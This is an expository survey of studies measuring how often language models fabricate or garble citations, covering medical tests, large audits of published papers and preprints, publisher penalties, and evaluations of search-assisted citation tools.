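Some courts have tried to require that citations be checked before filing. In late May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate. The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule on AI for all its cases but decided against it. Rule 11 already requires a reasonable inquiry, so a rule like Florida's mostly makes one step of that inquiry explicit. Schwartz could have checked by entering 925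 F.3d 1339 on a free website, which would have brought up *J.D. v. Azar*.

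## Fabricated references in medicine

References to medical papers often include a PubMed number, so anyone can open the record and compare its title with the one cited. Early versions of ChatGPT nearly always got the number wrong.

### The first tests, in 2023

In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 30 short papers on subjects such as recent advances in cardiology. The prompt asked for at least three references per paper, with PubMed numbers. Of the 115 references, 47% didn't exist, 46% were to real articles but had at least one wrong field, and only eight were correct. The PubMed number was wrong in 93% of the references, and the average reference had errors in 4.3 of its seven fields.

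The same week, Moskatel and Zhang (2023), in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, asked the same model whether each of 47 drugs prevents migraine, and requested three citations "if they exist". By coincidence, they also had 115 citations after removing duplicates. Of these, 76 (66%) cited papers that don't exist. Six more had a real paper's title but invented details, including the authors, which makes them misattributed works.

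Many of the invented papers listed real headache researchers as authors. ChatGPT attributed 16 of them to the journal *Headache* and named the journal's editor-in-chief as first author of two. Another, on the migraine drug erenumab, had a title similar to a real paper's, but its PubMed number belongs to an article about COVID-19 and children with diabetes.

ChatGPT gave real citations more often for drugs with an established use. Moskatel and Zhang list 26 of 42 citations as real for the 14 drugs that had US approval for migraine or good evidence behind them, compared with 18 of 81 for the other drugs with citations. The list of drugs also included five that nobody had studied for migraine. ChatGPT gave no citations for one of these and three invented ones for each of the other four. One invented citation was for a study of the heartburn drug famotidine combined with a painkiller, which,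 according to its summary, reduced attacks.

These rates are out of date, and some newer publications also report old results. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) found that 70% of ChatGPT's citations were hallucinated. The article came out in October 2026, but the tests were run in August and September 2024.

### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

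The difference between well-known and obscure subjects persisted in June 2025. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other on digital treatments, such as apps.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both |
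|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

Depression is by far the most studied of the three disorders, so the overall pattern fits Niimi's finding that models reproduce widely cited papers better. Familiarity also seems to affect the accuracy of citation details. Among citations to real works, 64% were fully correct for depression and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Of the 33 DOIs attached to fabricated citations, 21 led to unrelated articles.

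The effect of a narrower question is much less clear. Fabrication was higher in the specialised review for binge eating disorder but lower for body dysmorphic disorder. Each figure comes from a single generated review, and another run of the same prompt could have given a different result.

### ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test that followed in February and March 2026. The researchers turned 70 recommendations into questions, drawing on four American orthopaedic guidelines that cover hip fractures, shoulder injuries, a hip disorder in children and cancer of the thigh bone. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT and asked for supporting references. The 350 queries produced 2,736 references, which the students checked against PubMed.

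They classed 195 references (7.13%) as fabricated. Only 1,350 (49.34%) were correct in all seven fields, and every reference was fully correct in just 28 of the 350 answers.

| Field | References with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed number | 1,020 | 37.28% |
| Title | 840 | 30.70% |
| Pages | 752 | 27.49% |
| Volume | 700 | 25.58% |
| Journal | 517 | 18.90% |
| Authors | 444 | 16.23% |
| Year | 198 | 7.24% |

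ChatGPT often cut titles short or blended the titles of two similar studies. Some PubMed numbers were off by one digit, and others belonged to a different article in the same journal. When the journal was wrong, the volume and pages were often wrong too.

ChatGPT could search the web without being asked. Bernstein and colleagues didn't control or record when it did, so nobody knows how many references came from parametric memory. The results describe what an ordinary user of the paid product would have got. Only one student checked each answer, so some grading mistakes probably remain.

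### Fewer invented works, but many wrong details

Three of these studies count fabricated references separately from real ones that contain errors. In the last row of the table, the figure for wrong details is the total minus the fabricated and fully correct references.

| Model and date of test | Fully correct | Real work, wrong details | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, April 2023 | 7% | 46% | 47% |
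| GPT-4o, June 2025 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-5, early 2026 | 49% | 44% | 7% |

Real works with wrong details made up about half of the faulty references in 2023 and 86% in 2026, but their share of all references hardly changed. If the studies are comparable, correct references have mostly replaced invented ones.

There is good reason to doubt that the two studies' results are comparable. Linardon and colleagues accepted a reference as real only if its title and authors both closely matched an existing work, so some citations they classed as fabricated may be real works attributed to the wrong authors. Bernstein and colleagues classed any article missing from PubMed as fabricated, which could include real articles that PubMed doesn't index. They also counted a missing field as an error, whereas Linardon and colleagues left missing fields out.

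The measured fabrication rate depends most on how researchers treat wrong titles. In the ChatGPT-5 test, 840 references had a wrong title but only 195 counted as fabricated, so the students must have accepted at least 645 of them as garbled versions of real papers. They may well have been right, since many of the titles were just cut short. But if they had rejected every wrong title, they would have reported a fabrication rate of more than 30% from the same answers.

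It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from newer models. Bernstein and colleagues adapted their method from an earlier study by McCavitt and colleagues. That study found that 7.9% of references from the older, smaller GPT-4o mini were fabricated, almost the same as ChatGPT-5's rate, although the prompts and web browsing conditions differed.

Newer models still invent references when search is off. In December 2025, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues put 20 patients' questions about the skin condition rosacea to three chatbots, then asked for the sources behind each answer (*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2026). Reported hallucination rates for individual answers ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These ranges are rough because a single invented reference in an answer with eight gives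 a rate of 12.5%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. This was arguably the most accurate reply, since the follow-up was a request for the external references "used", and the model had no search and hadn't looked anything up.

A third orthopaedic result appears to contradict the low rate for ChatGPT-5. Singh and Chandrasekhar (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5 a surgeons' training exam in August 2025 and found that 33% of 88 checked references were "hallucinations". But they used that word both for references that don't exist and for real ones that don't support the claim. They also checked all 44 wrong answers and only 44 of the 159 right ones. Bad references accompanied 50% of the wrong answers and 15.9% of the right ones, so the rate for the whole exam would be about

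(44 × 0.50 + 159 × 0.159) / 203 ≈ 23%.

The link between fabricated references and wrong answers is the more useful finding, because someone who looks up a reference has a fair chance of noticing a problem when the medical advice is wrong.

### The Lancet audit

Elicitation studies can't show how many false references get into print. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues looked for them in 2.47 million biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 and held in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full-text articles. Their research letter, *Fabricated citations*, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) describe the method:

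1. The team extracted 125.6 million references and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed number.
2. Software fetched the record for each identifier from PubMed and Crossref and measured how closely it matched the reference.
3. A series of filters removed false alarms. The team used AI to recognise harmless differences such as informally abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).
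4. The team searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference that none of them held counted as fabricated. One that turned up under a different identifier counted as a reference error.

This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, most of which had only one or two. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers published in 2026 up to 18 February it was one in 277, roughly a tenfold increase on 2023. The widely quoted twelvefold rise is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which went from about four in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

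The method's precision was 91%, so about nine in every 100 references it called fabricated were not. If that rate applies to all 4,046 references, about 360 are false positives, or 1.5 per 10,000 papers. If these were spread evenly over time, they would account for more than a third of the low 2023 rate, and the true growth would be steeper than twelvefold. Practical Neurology notes that the team didn't measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the method finds.

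The audit probably missed a large share of fabricated references, because it covered only references with a PubMed number. An invented article has no PubMed number of its own, so the audit could count it only if the citation gave another article's number or one that doesn't exist. Invented works cited without a number were among the 23% of references that the team left out. Zhao and colleagues, whose four collections include PubMed Central, used a different method and reached a far larger total.

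Topaz and colleagues also relied on titles, defining fabricated references as those "whose claimed titles correspond to no existing publication". Like other title searches, this catches both wholly invented sources and invented works under real names, but does not distinguish between them. A misattributed work with a genuine title either passes or counts as a reference error. The audit therefore provides little information about wrong details, which were the main problem in the ChatGPT-5 test.

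Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, 57% more than the 10.6 for other papers. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, and if theirs were 57% longer, the rate per reference would be the same. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people who write reviews are more careless.

Topaz and colleagues link the sharp rise from mid-2024 to language models, and note that papers typically take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. At that pace, a paper submitted when ChatGPT was released in November 2022 would have been published by mid-2023, so the explanation also requires researchers to have taken about another year to adopt the tools and write their papers. That seems plausible, but the audit can't establish the cause. The team also mentions changes in which journals the archive indexes, as well as paper mills, which are businesses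 that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total.

At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They had acted on about 45.

### How a librarian found 12 false references

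Detecting a fabricated reference in a medical paper often depends on a reader who wants the cited article, because there is no opposing lawyer to check the references. Retraction Watch describes a case in which a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England couldn't find two references from a *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article about mental health after bowel surgery. The psychologist asked the librarian Jessica Waite for help.

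The references were recent, and Waite could usually find recent papers easily. Waite opened the journal issues where the two articles should have been and found different articles. Waite then searched for all 14 references in the article and found that 12 didn't exist.

The article's author said AI tools used in drafting had introduced false references and the wrong draft had gone to the journal. The author then sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 references, but its staff could verify only four. The 25 references in a third list appeared to be real. The author said the article's claims had not changed, so readers of the published version could not tell which claims had real research behind them.

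Peer review had missed all 12. Chris Graf, research integrity director at the publisher, Springer Nature, said that automatic checks are harder than they look because many references have no DOI and simple tools raise false alarms. An AI app used to polish one of Topaz's own papers inserted a false citation, which got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

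### Whether false references reach patients

Clinical guidelines tell doctors how to treat a condition, and the panels that write them rely heavily on review articles. A false reference could reach a guideline through one of these reviews. Suppose a researcher writes a claim and asks an AI tool for a source, and the tool invents one. If a review article containing the claim and the reference passes peer review, a guideline panel could repeat the claim and cite the review, or copy the reference without looking it up.

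A careful systematic review should stop an invented study from counting as evidence, because the reviewers need the full paper to extract its results. A claim in a paper's background section gets less scrutiny. Retraction Watch reports that Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from less important ones. Without that distinction, the audit's count of 4,046 is a poor measure of how much medical evidence is unsound.

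In one 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, and they named real urologists as authors. Columbia Nursing says that other papers already cite some of these references and that some appear in systematic reviews, but doesn't name the reviews. Topaz has also spoken of finding fabricated references in clinical guidelines.

In June 2025, slides prepared for the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines cited a nonexistent 2008 paper on the long-term effects on the brain of thimerosal, a vaccine preservative. Reuters' *US CDC vaccine presentation cites study that does not exist, author says* reported that Robert Berman, the scientist named as its author, denied that the paper existed. According to The Express Tribune, Berman had co-written a similarly titled study in another journal, with different conclusions.

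The Star Tribune's *As CDC vaccine experts debate study data, U fact-checker finds errors* describes how a researcher named Boulware had also searched for the study after noticing how strong the claim was, and couldn't find it. The CDC removed the slide before the meeting. Nobody has shown that AI produced the reference, which could equally be a person's garbled memory of Berman's real paper.

None of these accounts documents harm to a patient. Topaz told CBS News that doctors "could be" making decisions based on studies that never existed, and Laura-Maria Peltonen, a co-author of the audit, also describes the danger conditionally in the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Such harm would be hard to trace, because a patient's records rarely show which paper persuaded the doctor. If a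 doctor or patient acts directly on a chatbot's answer, such as the one about famotidine and migraine, there might be no published reference to find.

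## Fabricated references in published research papers

The *Lancet* audit could count an invented article only if its reference included a PubMed number. Zhao and colleagues used only titles, so they could cover many more fields. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: the preprint server arXiv; the biology preprint server bioRxiv; SSRN, which holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities; and a 10% sample of PubMed Central papers from 2020 to 2025.

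### Estimating the total

After the database searches, 1.54% of the references still had no match. The team looked these up in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clearly matching record or if several papers had cited the same title. Some of the remaining references were still real works, because no database is complete.

To allow for those, Zhao and colleagues used the same pre-ChatGPT baseline as in their analysis of authors' names. The unmatched share hardly changed until late 2022. It then rose, most steeply from mid-2024, and the team treated the increase as fabrication. This gives an estimate of the total but doesn't show which references are fabricated. Epidemiologists estimate heatwave deaths in much the same way, by counting deaths above the usual number for the season without deciding whether the heat killed any particular person.

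| Collection | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 fabricated references for the whole year in these four collections by assuming that the trend continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central. The team must have scaled that count up from the sample, since 0.27% of the sample's references would be only about 750 a month. SSRN's rate is by far the highest, but it is based on only about 40,000 references (767/0.0191), so an unusual batch of papers could have changed it a lot.

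Two other findings link the rise to language models. Fabricated references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44), and in individual manuscripts that showed more of these signs. The timing is slightly puzzling, because many researchers were already writing with chatbots in early 2023, more than a year before the steepest rise. Zhao and colleagues suggest that later tools, which search the web and put together references themselves, caused the steepest rise, but they didn't test this.

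### What could bias the estimate

Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, and there are good reasons to agree. One is that their method relies on titles, so it misses any misattributed reference with a real title. They think these are rare compared with the totals, but Denny and colleagues confirmed hallucinated references of this kind in their computing education audit, so the omission could matter.

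The method also misses the fabricated references that have spread the most, because the Google Scholar step counts a reference as real if several papers have already cited it. The team had a model discard references that didn't look academic, and it probably discarded some fabricated reports along with the real ones.

Other errors push the estimate up. The method assumes that the databases miss real works as often now as in 2022. If authors now cite more preprints that are too new to be indexed, the increase looks like fabrication, although the Google Scholar search should have removed many of these. A language model can also garble the title of a real article while formatting the reference, as Claude did in the Concord case, and the method would then count a real source as nonexistent.

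The figure of 146,932 is therefore probably too low as an estimate of all false references, but it could be too high or too low as an estimate of references to works that don't exist.

### Two audits that checked by hand

Other teams had people search for each suspicious reference, which takes much longer but produces a list of definite cases. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences, held from 2020 to 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references because it found no closely matching title. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for the flagged references. More than half (1,301) were real works, and another 490 were websites, code or other non-academic sources. That left 739 invalid references in 604 papers. The assistants could not trace 603 of these references, and the other 136 referred to real works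 but had wrong details.

Sakai and colleagues looked at 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 from three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295 of the papers.

| Team | What the rate measures | Earlier rate | Rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | References on arXiv, above the level before ChatGPT | Zero by definition | 0.39% (August) |
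| Xu and colleagues | Papers with an invalid reference | 0.89% (average for 2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Papers with a hallucinated reference | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |

Chatbots probably didn't cause the invalid references in most of the 604 papers that Xu and colleagues found. About 235 of the 14,607 papers from 2025 contained an invalid reference, compared with about 130 expected at the earlier average rate, so the increase was roughly 105 papers. One paper from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a 2021 conference. Xu and colleagues checked the conference proceedings and found no such paper.

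Sakai and colleagues found a lower initial rate, partly because their search was narrower. The rate rose quickly during 2025, reaching 3.7% of papers at EMNLP, the last of that year's three conferences. About two-thirds of the affected papers were in the main programme or its companion volume, not in workshops or side tracks. The increase seems to have continued into 2026, at least in computing education, where Denny and colleagues confirmed three hallucinated references in the SIGCSE Technical Symposium proceedings for 2025 and 17 in those for 2026.

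### Why rates per paper and per reference differ

A paper contains dozens of references, so a small share of false references can affect a much larger share of papers. The two rates are related by

share of papers affected = r × n / k,

where r is the share of references that are false, n is the average number of references per paper and k is the average number of false references in an affected paper. For Xu and colleagues' whole audit, r = 739/2,199,409 ≈ 0.034%, n ≈ 39 and k = 739/604 ≈ 1.22. This gives 0.034% × 39 / 1.22 ≈ 1.1% of papers.

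The same formula can convert Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv, where papers average about 30 references, into a share of affected papers. At a rate of 0.39%, nearly 10% of papers would be affected if those papers also averaged 1.22 false references each, or about 4% if they averaged three. Both figures are well above the 1.61% that Xu and colleagues found.

Some of the gap is expected because the conference papers had passed peer review and many were written before August 2025. Xu and colleagues also counted a reference only after people had searched for it by hand, while Zhao and colleagues relied on a statistical adjustment.

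But Xu and colleagues may also have missed many invalid references. To test this, they checked 400 of the references that their software had passed and found no invalid ones. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%. In 2.2 million references, that would be more than 16,000 invalid ones, over 20 times the number they reported.

Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had confirmed one hallucinated reference in it, so their results don't give a rate per reference.

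### How they get past moderators and reviewers

Most affected papers contain very few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the study period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In Xu and colleagues' audit, about nine in ten of the affected papers had a single invalid reference. Some papers have more, such as the computing education paper in which Denny and colleagues found seven.

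Reviewers can easily miss a single false reference. If one of a paper's 40 references is false and a reviewer checks five at random, the chance of picking the false one is 12.5%. If three reviewers each did this independently, at least one would pick it about a third of the time.

Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers recruited through social media and emails to 300 authors and committee members, and got 94 usable responses. Of the 30 people who answered as reviewers, 23 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission.

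The authors weren't much more careful. In the same survey, 39 of the 94 respondents (41.5%) said they copy BibTeX entries, the data that software uses to format references, without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. The numbers are small, and the true shares could be higher because people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys. Over 90% of respondents thought that authors are mainly responsible for accurate citations, which may help explain why reviewers leave the checking to them.

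Fabricated references also seem more common in papers by less experienced researchers. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central the difference was 27%. Newer researchers know less of the literature and are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar. They have also become much more productive since 2022, and by 2025 the gap in output had closed.

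Preprint servers don't have reviewers. arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission suits the site and meets basic scholarly standards, but they don't systematically check its references. Zhao and colleagues got access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators therefore stop a disproportionate number of fabricated references, probably because the manuscripts containing them have other faults.

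Even so, the team estimates that 78.8% of fabricated references end up in accepted manuscripts, because arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, accepted manuscripts must have contained about 17 times as many references as rejected ones, since 17/(17 + 4.5) ≈ 79%.

Journals remove few of the fabricated references that remain in preprints. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions, in PubMed Central, of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. If that figure covers every unmatched reference, it is probably too high for fabricated ones, because editors have no reason to remove a reference to a real work that the databases missed. The sample also excludes preprints that journals rejected. A journal's prestige offers limited protection. The top tenth of journals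 by impact had markedly lower rates and the bottom tenth had higher ones, with no consistent trend in between.

Peer review at the computational linguistics conferences may work slightly better. Sakai and colleagues' software found suspicious references in 30.3% of public submissions from the round linked to ACL 2025 and in 17.7% of the papers that ACL accepted that year. This is weak evidence that reviewers filter out fabricated references, because most suspicious references turn out to be real and only about a sixth of submissions were public.

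### How false references spread

One of the 100 false references from NeurIPS 2025 is to "Neuralrgb-d: Neural representations for depth estimation and scene mapping", supposedly from a 2022 computer vision conference. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari traces it to the first version of a preprint on endoscopy by Beltran and others, who corrected it in later versions. Ansari calls this "contamination inheritance" and suggests a language model learned the reference from the preprint during training.

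The NeurIPS authors seem more likely to have copied the reference from the preprint than to have got it from a model trained on the preprint. The preprint dates from December 2024 and the NeurIPS deadline was in May 2025, which left little time for a company to train and release such a model. Niimi's results also suggest that models rarely reproduce a reference that appears only once or twice in their training data. A tool with web search could also have found the reference in the preprint, or two groups using the same model might have got the same fabricated reference separately.

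Google Scholar can make a fabricated reference look real even to someone who checks it, because it may create an entry for an item that appears only in other papers' reference lists. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", credited to Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang at ACL 2024. No such paper exists, but at least two papers cite it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, which would format this fabricated reference like a real one.

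Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. They also warn that future models will train on papers containing these references and learn to repeat them. That could happen, but nobody has yet measured how often it does.

Some false references spread from sources other than language models. The most repeated error in Xu and colleagues' audit, found in 16 papers, is a wrong title for "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", a real paper from 2020. The wrong version adds "under data shift" to the end. The citation button on OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to handle submissions, returns this incorrect title, so the researchers may have copied it from there. Treating the error as a sign of AI use would probably lead to false accusations against 16 groups of researchers.

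### Penalties at arXiv and the AI conferences

arXiv has the toughest published penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Hallucinated references were the first example. As 404 Media reported, Dietterich said that after the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue would have to accept an author's papers before arXiv did.

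arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a slightly milder version. According to CERN Courier (2026), suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and only some of them will have to submit peer-reviewed work first. Three such submissions are typically enough to end the restriction. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed, but it wouldn't suspend thousands of members of a large physics collaboration because of one paper. The underlying rule isn't new. arXiv's policy already made authors responsible for incorrect references that an AI tool had generated.

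The main AI conferences have different rules.

- **ACL** rejected more than 100 papers in 2026 after it had already accepted them. Software flagged possible problems in the final versions, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the references didn't exist. The chairs said the rule applied whether a person or a model had written the reference, according to ACL's statement. The authors can resubmit through the normal process.
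- **ICLR** rejects papers without review if their authors used language models extensively and didn't disclose it. The ICLR chairs named hallucinated references as a frequent result of careless use. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* also requires a section on AI use in every paper.
- **NeurIPS** treats hallucinated citations as a violation of its code of conduct. The passage of the 2026 handbook that covers them doesn't give a specific penalty, though the passage on plagiarism does, as NeurIPS (2026) sets out.

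Sakai and colleagues had argued against penalties like ACL's. They pointed out that authors may have copied a false reference from a database in good faith, and that reviewers had accepted the papers for their contributions. They think a correction is often enough when a paper has only a few false references. The ACL chairs held that authors must confirm that every source exists, however they found it.

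ACL's rule is easier to apply consistently, because the chairs only need to show that a cited work doesn't exist. arXiv also has to show that the authors failed to check a model's output, and a phantom reference copied from Google Scholar doesn't prove that they used a model. But under ACL's rule, someone can lose a publication over a single copied reference that doesn't affect the paper's results.

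Both rules depend on first finding the fabricated references, which is a lot of work. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that GPTZero's software flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 references in ICLR 2026 submissions for manual checking. At the pace of Xu and colleagues' assistants, who checked each flagged reference at least twice, checking those 9,000 would take one person nearly five years.

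arXiv has an even larger number of papers to deal with. Research integrity specialists welcomed its ban but doubted that it could enforce the policy at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). If each affected paper had two fabricated references, Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 would mean nearly 1,700 such papers on arXiv in one month. arXiv now limits each author to two new submissions a month, yet it received 42,000 papers in October 2026, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. It uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers to find suspect papers, but Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools don't stay useful for long, because AI systems change and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

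## What searching before citing prevents, and the errors it leaves

arXiv's bans and ACL's rejections come after someone has already submitted a false reference. Searching first could stop a model from writing one, because the model can start from the record of a real work. It still has to pick the right record and reproduce it correctly. In the largest test of this, about half of the references had at least one wrong or missing field even with web search on.

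### Four steps from a request to a reference

1. The model writes a search query. If it decides not to search, it relies on parametric memory, and any of the three types of fabricated citation can result.
2. A search engine ranks the results. The right paper may be missing or far down the list, so the model may choose a different one. That reference leads to a real work, though perhaps not one that supports the claim. The results can also include a phantom, such as a Google Scholar entry for an article that exists only in other papers' reference lists. A model that copies the entry faithfully then cites an invented work.
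3. The model reads what it found. It may get only a short extract, or the website may block it, which leaves some fields unknown.
4. The model writes the reference. If it fills the gaps from memory or changes what it read, a real paper can end up with the wrong authors (a misattributed work) or with another paper's DOI.

In the Concord case, a lawyer had already found the right article, so the error came from the last two steps. Searching should therefore prevent most citations of invented works, but it does less to prevent misattributed ones.

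### Letting a program copy the record

Szeider (2026) tested the writing step separately in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*. Szeider took 104 papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and described each one loosely, as in "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then had to find the papers and produce their records in three set-ups. In the first, it had only web search. In the second, it searched DBLP and wrote out the record itself. In the third, it searched DBLP and chose an entry, and a program copied that entry straight into a file. The table gives average percentages over three runs.

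| Result | Web search | DBLP, model writes the record | DBLP, program copies the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right paper, every field right | 28.2 | 47.1 | 82.7 |
| Right paper, details missing | 16.4 | 36.5 | 0 |
| Right paper, wrong details | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong paper | 18.6 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Nothing found | 30.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

DBLP mainly helped the model find papers. The model found the right paper 51.3% of the time with web search and about 83% of the time with DBLP. But when the model wrote the record itself, DBLP hardly improved how often it got everything right once it had found the paper (47.1/83.6 ≈ 56%, against 28.2/51.3 ≈ 55% with web search). Its mistakes with DBLP were less serious, because it left fields out instead of making them up. With web search alone, it changed the author "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and invented page numbers when it couldn't find the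 real ones.

In the third set-up, the model can't garble a name because it passes on only the code for DBLP's entry. If it gets the code wrong, the program either reports an error or fetches a different real record.

The perfect copying is partly a result of the test's design, since Szeider also took the correct answers from DBLP. Every paper in the test was in DBLP, which wouldn't be true of a real reading list. None of the set-ups did much to stop the model from citing the wrong paper. Some descriptions, such as "Chaki ieee25", fit several papers, and the model had no way to ask which one Szeider meant.

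### Three models and 931 papers

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a much larger test in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash their makers' web search tools and tested them on 931 papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. The three groups of papers were highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, papers in the bottom quarter of their journal or conference for citations, and papers from 2025 and 2026. Each prompt gave a paper's title and first author and asked for a BibTeX entry. They scored nine fields, including the volume, pages and DOI.

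| Percentage correct | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fields, popular papers | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Fields, little-cited papers | 81.4 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
| Fields, recent papers | 56.9 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 65.0 |
| Fields, all papers | 81.4 | 80.4 | 88.9 | 83.6 |
| Whole entries | 46.1 | 53.0 | 53.6 | 50.9 |

An entry is fully correct only if every field is right, which is why 83.6% of fields were correct but only 50.9% of entries were. About eight of the nine fields apply to a typical paper, so if errors were independent, only about 23% of entries would be fully correct. The actual share is higher because errors cluster in the same entries, as they did in the references that Chen and colleagues collected without search.

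Most of the errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% partly right, 1.8% fabricated and 1.0% substituted. Some fields were missing because the model returned no entry at all. Every BibTeX entry states its publication type, and the error rates for that field suggest that the model returned no entry up to about 5% of the time. A model that can't find a paper is arguably right to return nothing, but every missing field is still scored as an error.

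The models searched for 97.4% of the entries, yet did far better on popular papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they search, often finding the right paper but reconstructing its details. That may be true, but the search tools don't show whether a model copied a field or recalled it. Popular papers are also easier to find because they appear on more websites, which could explain some of the difference.

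One of the paper's own checks supports this second explanation. GPT-5's stated knowledge ends in October 2024, but its accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for papers from 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Both groups are too new for the model to have memorised, so memory can't easily explain the drop, but slow indexing can. Gemini's 83.4% accuracy on recent papers also shows that a model can do fairly well without having memorised them. Gemini consulted a median of eight sources per entry, compared with GPT-5's 50, so its advantage didn't come from looking at more pages.

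The accuracy for authors is overstated because the scoring checked only the first author's surname, which was already in the prompt. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every surname to match, accuracy fell from 90.7% to 79.6%. Of the 310 entries that no longer counted as correct, a third left out co-authors, 27% differed only in how they formatted names, and 23%, or about 71 entries, had surnames that overlapped little with the real ones. These misattributed works make up roughly 2.5% of all entries, even though the models could search.

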